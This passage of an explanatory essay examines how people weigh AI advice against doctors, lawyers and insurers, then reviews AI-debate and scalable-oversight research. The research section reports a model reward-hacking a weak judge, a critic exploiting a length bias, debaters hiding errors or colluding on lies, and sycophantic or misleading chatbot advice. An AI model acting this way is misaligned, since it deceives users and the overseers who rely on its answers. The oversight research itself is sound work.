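Disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain, which lowered trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* links laziness to disagreement instead, which contradicts the paper's abstract. Penn State also reports that disagreement created more uncertainty among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans, who are presumably also the most likely to check their doctor's advice with a chatbot.

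Patients ought to trust the recommendation less if the AI has found a real error, so less trust is not always a worse outcome. In this experiment, however, the researchers decided whether the AI would agree, so its opinion was not evidence of whether the therapy was suitable. The experiment was also small, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a doctor the patient has known for years.

A larger experiment suggests that patients' reactions depend on whether the AI or the radiologist reports the higher risk. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 American adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. In one version, the radiologist saw a 7 mm nodule with a 1% to 2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. The AI measured the same nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5% to 15%,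 and recommended more imaging immediately. A second version swapped the two readings. In a third, the AI's reading matched the radiologist's, and in a fourth there was no AI.

| | No AI | AI agreed | Radiologist advised more testing than AI | Radiologist advised less testing than AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the radiologist, out of 6 | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.01 |
| Chose the test the radiologist recommended | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
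| Rating of the radiologist, out of 10 | 7.45 | 7.55 | 7.58 | 6.82 |

Radiologists lost patients' confidence only when they recommended less testing than the AI. Even people who generally prefer less medical care did not agree with these radiologists significantly more than people with no strong preference did. Participants could not tell which measurement was right, so if they feared a missed cancer more than an unnecessary scan, it was understandable that they sided with the recommendation for more testing.

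A doctor who cares about patient satisfaction therefore has a reason to give in when the AI recommends more care, whether or not it is right. This could matter a lot with consumer chatbots because some err on the side of caution, as ChatGPT Health often did with minor problems in the Mount Sinai test. If patients make many requests for tests they don't need, doctors will find those requests the hardest to refuse.

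### Whether to tell the doctor

Drawing on her experiments, Spassova told Monash University that, for now, clients are better off not telling their advisers that they consulted AI, particularly when the relationship is new.

Many patients already kept quiet about their internet searches. Tan and Goonawardene found that the most common reason was fear that the doctor would feel challenged. Some patients silently compared the doctor's advice with what they had read. Others asked questions based on their reading without saying so.

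A good objection may be judged more fairly if the client doesn't mention that AI helped, since the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' experiments marked down answers they knew came from AI. A patient who finds a discrepancy like the one in the ultrasound report can point to the two numbers, whether or not a chatbot helped her see why they matter.

Keeping quiet about the objection itself is much riskier. If a patient never mentions her doubts, the doctor can't correct a misunderstanding or reconsider the diagnosis in response. Tan and Goonawardene reviewed a study of 120 rheumatology patients in which both patients and doctors were more satisfied with appointments where they discussed information from the internet, even when the patient did not say where it came from. That may partly be because patients and doctors who get on well talk more. Still, most of the surveys suggest that patients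 overestimate how badly doctors will react.

Sometimes a doctor needs to know that advice came from a chatbot. Benjamin Tolchin could guess what the relative who wanted more fluids had left out only because he knew the relative had used ChatGPT. By asking what the patient typed and what the chatbot answered, a doctor can find out whether the chatbot had the relevant facts.

Patients have the strongest reason to be open with a doctor about an AI's advice when they have already acted on it, as Bowen Wan's parents allege she did. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient has cut her dose may misread her symptoms, prescribe something unsuitable or fail to warn her of the danger. A patient who is worried about giving offense can leave out the chatbot, but she still needs to tell the doctor that she cut her dose.

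## AI-assisted challenges in courts and formal appeals

A court has to rule on a properly filed claim, and an insurer has to answer a proper appeal, whereas a doctor can dismiss a patient's objection. The rulings also leave a record, which should make it easier to find out whether AI-assisted challenges are mostly justified or mistaken.

The evidence is limited, however, because most of it is about people who represent themselves in court, many of whom never had a lawyer whose advice they could reject. Their cases mainly show what happens when AI makes it easier to bring any kind of formal challenge.

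### More people are suing without a lawyer

For about 20 years, roughly 11% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases, involved someone representing themselves. That share reached 16.8% in the year to September 2025, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs representing themselves. It was concentrated in areas where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent from patent and securities fraud cases.

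Shah and Levy also ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 but 18% of those from early 2026. Some of these came from lawyers, so the figure doesn't measure how many self-represented people use AI.

Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, which makes it hard to prove that AI caused the rise in self-representation. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares other cases with those of prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' cases, or 5.7 points after allowing for earlier trends. About 90% of prisoners' cases already involved self-representation, so that share had little room to grow, but the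 result also held on a scale that partly allows for this. Small claims in California, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear, did not increase.

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts is not convinced that AI explains the rise in self-represented filings. He told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that economic trouble could also explain it, and that these filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But the recent increase is about six times as large, so the economy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

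### What happens to their cases

Shah and Levy compared how self-represented people's cases ended before and after ChatGPT's release, counting only cases that finished within 180 days.

| How the case ended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

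The proportions of settlements and dismissals barely changed, but their numbers roughly doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 by mid-2025, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, which is about five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Neither outcome proves who was right, since a company may settle a bad claim to avoid the cost of a trial, and a judge may dismiss a good one because it was filed in the wrong court.

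Complaints that look AI-written seem to do worse. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored complaints for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI overuses, and flagged those that looked AI-written. Among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged ones cited more law. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in flagged cases and 8.4% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), Colbert, who worked at a firm that defends companies, similarly describes filings that looked "increasingly professional while remaining legally unsound."

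Some of the gap in dismissals may come from the timing of the complaints. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are more recent on average, and recent cases that have already finished are more likely to have been dismissed quickly. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by tracking every case for the same 180 days. People who relied on AI may also have had weaker claims to begin with.

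### Why both kinds of challenge increase

One might expect cheaper filing to attract mainly bad claims. Zhang and colleagues' model of the decision to sue suggests that it can attract good ones too. In a simplified version, a person without a lawyer files a claim if

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *v* is the amount at stake and *c* is the cost of filing.

The federal filing fee is $405. Suppose that drafting a complaint takes time and effort worth another $395, and that AI reduces this to $45. One woman has a 5% chance of winning $10,000, so her claim is worth $500 on average. Another has a 60% chance of winning $1,000, so hers is worth $600. Neither would file at a total cost of $800, but both would at $450. The court then has to read both claims to find out that one will almost certainly fail and the other will probably succeed.

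A chatbot could also keep bad claims out of court by telling people they have no case. Those people never appear in court records, so nobody knows how many there are.

### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes make up legal cases, and people submit them to courts. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. By October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries involving self-represented people (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). The split was about the same in June, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

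Professionals have this problem too. The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But lawyers can look up a case in a legal database, and are supposed to, while many laypeople don't know how. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher Willison quotes, calls it a scandal that AI tools have failed so many people who cannot afford a lawyer.

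The database cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many fakes go undetected. A fake citation also doesn't mean that the challenge itself was mistaken. A tenant with a good defense may cite a case that doesn't exist, though this gives the judge reason to doubt everything else the tenant says.

### A tenant who won and a claimant who lost

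Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, fell behind on her rent and lost a jury trial over her eviction. She had a lawyer's help at trial, according to the San Antonio Observer's *ChatGPT, Your Honor. Americans Are Ditching Lawyers for AI*. She then appealed on her own, using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See*, which draws on NBC News' reporting, says ChatGPT identified possible errors in the judge's procedural decisions, told her what she could do about them and drafted responses to the court. After several months, she got the eviction notice overturned. NBC News' *These people ditched lawyers for ChatGPT in court* reports that she avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent.

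Unlike the medical rescue stories, White's story ends with a ruling against a professional's decision. But she won on procedural objections, so the ruling does not show that she had paid what she owed.

Graciela Dela Torre tried and failed to reopen a disability claim that she had settled with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024, when she agreed never to revive it. About a year after settling, she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her that the settlement was final. According to the Daily Journal, Nippon alleges that she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and that ChatGPT said she was. She fired her lawyers. According to the National Law Review, Nippon claims that ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case and supplied legal arguments, including that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

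The court proved her lawyer right in February 2025, when it denied the motion and ruled that "second thoughts" were not a valid reason to reopen a settled case. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon's claim that she still went on to file dozens of motions with no legitimate purpose. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Posed as a Lawyer, Convinced an Illinois Woman to Fire Hers* adds that some filings allegedly relied on invented cases.

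If Nippon's account is accurate, Dela Torre gave ChatGPT her lawyer's letter and still didn't get a sound answer. She might have got a more useful one by asking whether a court could reopen the case instead of whether her lawyer was manipulating her.

### Whose legal advice people would act on

Dela Torre may have been unusually unhappy with her lawyer, but other people also find a chatbot's legal advice persuasive. For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in Britain. They wrote 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, and got answers from GPT-4o and three lawyers.

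In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. The half who didn't know who had written each answer gave the chatbot's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. The other half knew the source and rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. The main difference was that the lawyers' advice scored higher when people knew that lawyers had written it. Telling people that advice came from AI did not lower its score.

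In a second experiment, 78 people who didn't know the source again favored the chatbot, by 7.08 to 6.82. In the third, 110 people tried to tell the two apart and did slightly better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.59.

Schneiders and colleagues tested whose advice people would follow, but did not assess whether any of the advice was correct. In one question, a homeowner says that the council has refused permission for a metal fence. GPT-4o advised complying with the council, while the lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission unless the house is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a fence she was entitled to build.

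The lawyers were also at a disadvantage because they don't normally give advice in a single paragraph. One of them was a co-author of the paper, although none had seen the chatbot's answers. Those answers were shorter but used more complex language, which readers may have mistaken for quality.

### Appeals against insurers

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient can appeal. Few do, partly because the refusal letters are hard to understand, according to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. In 2024, private Medicare plans refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and providers appealed only 11.5% of those refusals, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF figures that IntuitionLabs cites. In other data that IntuitionLabs cites, patients won about a third of internal appeals in 2024, with insurers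 upholding 66% of refusals.

Several services now use AI to write the appeals. Claimable charges $50 a case and Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, charges nothing, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. In one early count, about 4,000 patients had used Claimable, and roughly three in four had won. That success rate is more than double one of the comparison rates above and slightly below the other, so it does not show that AI improves a patient's chances. Patients who pay $50 may also have stronger cases than average. Nobody appears to have published a fair test, which would compare AI-written and ordinary appeals over similar refusals. There is also no overall count of AI-written appeals, since patients can use any chatbot without telling the insurer.

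At least one such appeal corrected a professional's error. Joani Reisen had taken Concerta for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder for more than a decade when her insurer stopped covering it. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) recounts that she lost two appeals despite her doctors' support, then turned to Counterforce and won. In a statement that Moneywise quotes, the insurer admitted that an outside physician had overlooked the diagnosis in her medical records and that a second one had found it. The AI-written letter prompted another review, though a third letter from her doctors might have done the same.

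Appeals are a promising use of AI because so many of them succeed. As in the invented example of 1,000 judgments, challenges do the most good where the original decision is often wrong. But the 80.7% figure covers only refusals that someone thought worth appealing, and an insurer may reverse a refusal because it received new documents rather than because it made a mistake.

If AI encourages more people to appeal, the success rate may well fall. The Medicare figures imply about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. If the number of appeals doubled and the new ones succeeded 40% of the time, the overall success rate would drop to about 60%, but about 190,000 more patients would win. Insurers would also have to review about 280,000 more unsuccessful appeals.

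### Who pays for the sorting

AI saves time for the person who makes a challenge but not for those who must answer it. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of self-represented people's court cases. By mid-2025 there were 38% more entries per case than before ChatGPT and, because there were also more cases, 158% more per court. Lawyers may also be adding to courts' work by using AI, since cases with lawyers on both sides had 23% more entries too.

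Federal courts have kept up so far, and the share of self-represented people's cases that finish within 180 days has not fallen. But only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that some judges have called the trend an "existential threat" to the federal judiciary. If overloaded judges start to skim filings, they could miss more of the good claims. The pressure is probably greater in state courts, which hear over 90% of American cases, but comparable data on them are missing.

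Better models won't necessarily make filings quicker to check. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that newer models cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 still invented citations, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Software can help check whether a case exists, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

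Opponents pay as well, even when they win. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49% in a year. Employers have to answer each one, whatever its merits. Nippon is suing OpenAI to recover its costs from the Dela Torre dispute, accusing the company of practicing law without a license. The case was still pending in October, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). If Nippon wins, AI companies may have to pay some of the cost of mistaken challenges, which would give them a reason to make their chatbots more likely to tell people that their lawyer is right.

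## Whether weaker judges find the truth by watching stronger sides debate

Jurors can decide between two experts who know far more than they do, because each side can expose the other's mistakes. AI safety researchers are testing whether people could judge AI systems in a similar way.

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for weaker judges to supervise more capable AI systems. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only if people can recognize a good answer. As Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explain in *AI safety via debate*, people can often judge something they couldn't do themselves, such as a robot's backflip, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to notice. If raters can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds true, the training teaches the AI to sound truthful whether or not it is.

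### How debate works

Irving and his co-authors proposed that two AI systems debate each question. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that an AI trained to win such debates against a copy of itself would learn that honesty is the best strategy. After training, it could answer questions without a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge only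 has to weigh the objections that the two sides consider strongest, rather than compare every destination.

A short debate can settle a question that the judge could not work through alone. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million (there are 78,498). She must also say how many are in each half of that range. Her total is wrong, so at least one of those two counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

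This method can be stated more generally. Let *H* be the judge's verdict on a question *q*. Without a debate, the judge can confirm only that some argument *x* supports the answer:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*).

With a debate, the judge's verdict can reflect a much longer condition:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …).

In words, Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge sides with her. Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class of problems is much larger than the class such a judge could check without a debate.

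But people are not algorithms, and real debaters miss things. In a small first experiment, the researchers had an AI judge identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar had to commit to one false answer in advance. Without that rule, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

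The debaters in that experiment could not lie about the pixels themselves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether truth would still have the advantage where statements are harder to check, and whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

### Consultancy and the early experiments

Researchers usually test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person who questions one chatbot about its answer is in much the same position as this judge. But consultancy is deliberately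 harsher than ordinary chatbot use, because ordinary chatbots are not instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time.

The first debate experiments with people were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish's team found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

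Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates. They adapted sandwiching, in which non-experts work with an AI and experts' answers serve as the standard, by replacing the AI with skilled human debaters. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. Judges chose the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In about half of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

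A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI systems could help too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used similar stories, people were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive and had another AI judge them. This made the judge more accurate in debates, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate with consultants.

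In both experiments, the debaters could quote the story, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. Debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge the right passages. When Zachary Kenton's team gave AI judges the same information as the debaters in 2024, the results were mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, debate offered little benefit over simply asking the judge the question, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

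### Claims that people already have opinions about

Unlike the judges of those stories, people often already have an opinion on the question being debated. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They used 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A typical question was whether homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks.

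Participants first judged whether a claim was true and rated their confidence. They then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talked with a single GPT-4o consultant, and judged the claim again. In both versions, the AI systems could cite sources and participants could ask questions. The table separates the consultancies by whether the consultant argued for the truth.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
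|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy, all | 448 | 61% | 60% |
| Consultant argued for the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Consultancy changed people's minds a great deal, but about equally toward right and wrong answers. When people started out right and the consultant argued against them, half ended up wrong.

The average for consultancy therefore depends on how often the consultant is right, which the researchers set at about half the time. If people had responded in the same way to a consultant who was right 70% of the time, they would have been right about 70% of the time, as they were after debates, and with a more reliable consultant they would have done better than after debates. Debate's advantage is that people don't need to know in advance which adviser to trust.

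Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% with debate and fell from 63% to 56% with consultancy. Skeptics improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with consultancy, and the difference between their final scores under the two methods could be due to chance. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so their general views about the pandemic seem to have had little effect on how well they judged these particular claims. This makes the study a weaker test of whether debate works against strong prejudice than it first appears.

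Debate also improved people's calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who was 50% confident every time would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than people did after debates and much better than they did after consultancies. People were overconfident in both settings, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

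### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of human organs. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for them. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government funded research into such flights but concluded they were not viable.

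The full study had 507 human judges, who each saw only one debate or consultancy. The table shows the results for those who judged the same pair of statements before and after the debate or consultancy and did not discuss it with anyone else.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
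| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence before, out of 100 | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after, out of 100 | 68 | 73 |

Consultants corrected 41% of the people who started out wrong, slightly more than debates (35%). But they also talked 44% of those who started out right into the wrong answer, compared with 11% for debates. People became most confident after consultancy, even though it had not made them more accurate.

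The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the group started out less accurate than a coin toss, and its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Two other groups also watched a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Combining all three groups, with 324 people in total, provides firmer evidence. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is a smaller gain, but the final score is clearly better than chance.

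After a debate, people were also right more often when they were more confident. In a pooled sample, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those in which people were at least 85% confident. People were still overconfident in those judgments.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps people answer a related question the debate did not cover. Someone who learned from one debate that supersonic passenger jets existed might judge a statement about a later accident more accurately. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the plausible range for the final score is 49% to 67%.

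AI judges benefited less consistently than people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while several other models barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The strongest of these judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, and no specialist checked them. The questions were also about simple facts. Debate may help less when someone can't work out how a dozen findings fit together than when they just didn't know that an aircraft existed.

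### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), examines why debate helps some judges and not others. They gave AI systems programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see everything the debaters saw, then judged whether the solution was correct.

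In the comparison version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is fairer than the usual form of consultancy, because the proposer never had to argue for an answer it considered wrong.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions rose by roughly 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judges became better at rejecting wrong solutions. The critic made no detectable difference in the other two pairs.

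The pairs in which debate helped differed from the others in two ways. First, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A critic that is no better than the judge at this has nothing useful to add, even if it writes well.

Second, the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in most of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, judges did so in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. These judges took the critic's objection as testimony and summarized it, though they could have tested it.

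The evidence for these two conditions is limited. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment cannot show whether debate would work with only one of them. All the judges were AI models, and every problem had an answer that a computer could check. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that the same conditions apply to research plans or other work that is harder to grade.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the solution and one critique did about as well as those who saw the full debate, and the two groups reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not provide the same benefit, so one independent check helped judges more than additional arguments from models defending their own work.

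### Arguments that nobody can untangle

The prime number example works because Bob can always tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted. A dishonest debater could hide an error by breaking an easy question into parts too hard for anyone to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a chain of 100 technical claims, one of which is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the wrong claim. The judge sees 100 claims that Bob has failed to refute, and may well side with Alice.

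*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that Bob estimate the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the flaw. Bob could say that each of Alice's 100 claims is 99% likely to be true. If their errors are independent, there is only about a 37% chance that all 100 are true, so he can doubt the conclusion without singling out any claim as false. To challenge him, Alice has to pick a claim and argue that his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. According to the paper, this method reduces the problem but has limitations.

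Even an honest debate may be too difficult for the judge to follow. Irving and colleagues imagined two AI systems arguing over a proof thousands of pages long, with mostly unfamiliar terms. The judge could still check one small logical step, but the researchers were unsure whether people are good at checking steps full of words they don't understand.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that weaker judges should not have to pick a winner. In their method, two AI models that disagree look for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they agree, the judge mainly has to confirm the result, and if they don't, the judge has a narrower question to decide. On difficult expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method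 and 49.2% with standard debate.

That is a large improvement, but Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. If the models agree on a wrong answer, the judge hears no objection to it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides when they seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies. Cooperation may therefore work well when models are honest but make mistakes, while adversarial debate has a stronger case when they might deceive people.

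Judges can also protect themselves by choosing what to check. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organizer's AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records, so a persuasive explanation from the AI makes no difference. With 29 checks, the chance of finding a violation is about 95% if a tenth of the requirements are violated, but only about 3% if one in 1,000 is. This approach works best when a false claim has many consequences that can each be checked separately. Zhang and colleagues account for human mistakes mathematically, but they have tested the idea only with AI models playing both roles.

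### Exploiting the judge's weaknesses

A debater who wants to win may learn to appeal to the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may be unable to correct it in a few short statements.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a debater exploiting a different bias. Most debate experiments test only whether a debate helps the judge, but this one also used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to get higher and higher scores from the judge while its answers got worse, a failure known as reward hacking.

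Adding a critic largely prevented this. The judge stayed about as good at recognizing correct answers, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers themselves, which the judge did not have, produced 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy only modestly, but with it, accuracy held up as training continued. This matters because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

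In early runs, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every debate. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. They acknowledge that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point.

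Using several judges might reduce the effect of any one person's bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had already judged the same debate into groups of three and counting their votes. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43% before the debate to 63% afterwards, or from 46% to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further, so the benefit came from combining separate judgments.

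Using several judges helps less if they all make the same mistakes. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time after a discussion and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panels combined different models with different assigned backgrounds, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and the discussion made the panels more accurate. The experiment cannot show whether the different models or the different backgrounds caused the change.

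## How a patient between a doctor and a chatbot differs from a debate judge

Like a debate judge, a patient whose chatbot disagrees with her doctor has to choose between two advisers who know more about the subject than she does. People who watched AI debates often became more accurate, but she may not benefit in the same way because her situation differs from theirs in at least six ways.

| | Judge in a debate experiment | Patient with a doctor and a chatbot |
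|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the sides | Researchers, who give one side the right answer | Nobody, and both sides can be wrong |
| Whether the sides are equally able | Usually, since both are copies of one model | No, each can do things the other can't |
| Whether they answer each other | Yes, over several rounds | Only if the patient carries messages between them |
| What each side gains by winning | Winning is its only goal | The doctor and the AI company have other interests |
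| What only the judge knows | Very little | Her symptoms, history and values |
| Whether the judge has a stake | A small payment at most | Her health |

### Sides, last words and interests

Debate experiments usually guarantee that one side is right, but a doctor and a chatbot can both be wrong. A sycophantic chatbot also tends to support whatever the patient already suspects. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by not telling their debaters what the judge believed. They also had both debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier research suggested that judges favor whoever speaks second. A patient who asks a chatbot about her appointment afterward hears the chatbot's view second, which may give it the same advantage.

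A chatbot's advice can also reflect what its maker wants to avoid. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, randomly choosing which patients could use a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. The researchers attribute this to AI companies' fear of lawsuits, since a patient might sue over a harmful drug but an unnecessary test costs the company nothing.

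Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on users was probably much larger. The experiment can't show how many of the avoided prescriptions were unnecessary. But the chatbot warned about antibiotics nearly every time, so a patient could learn very little from the warning about whether her own doctor was wrong to prescribe them.

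### Closer to consultancy

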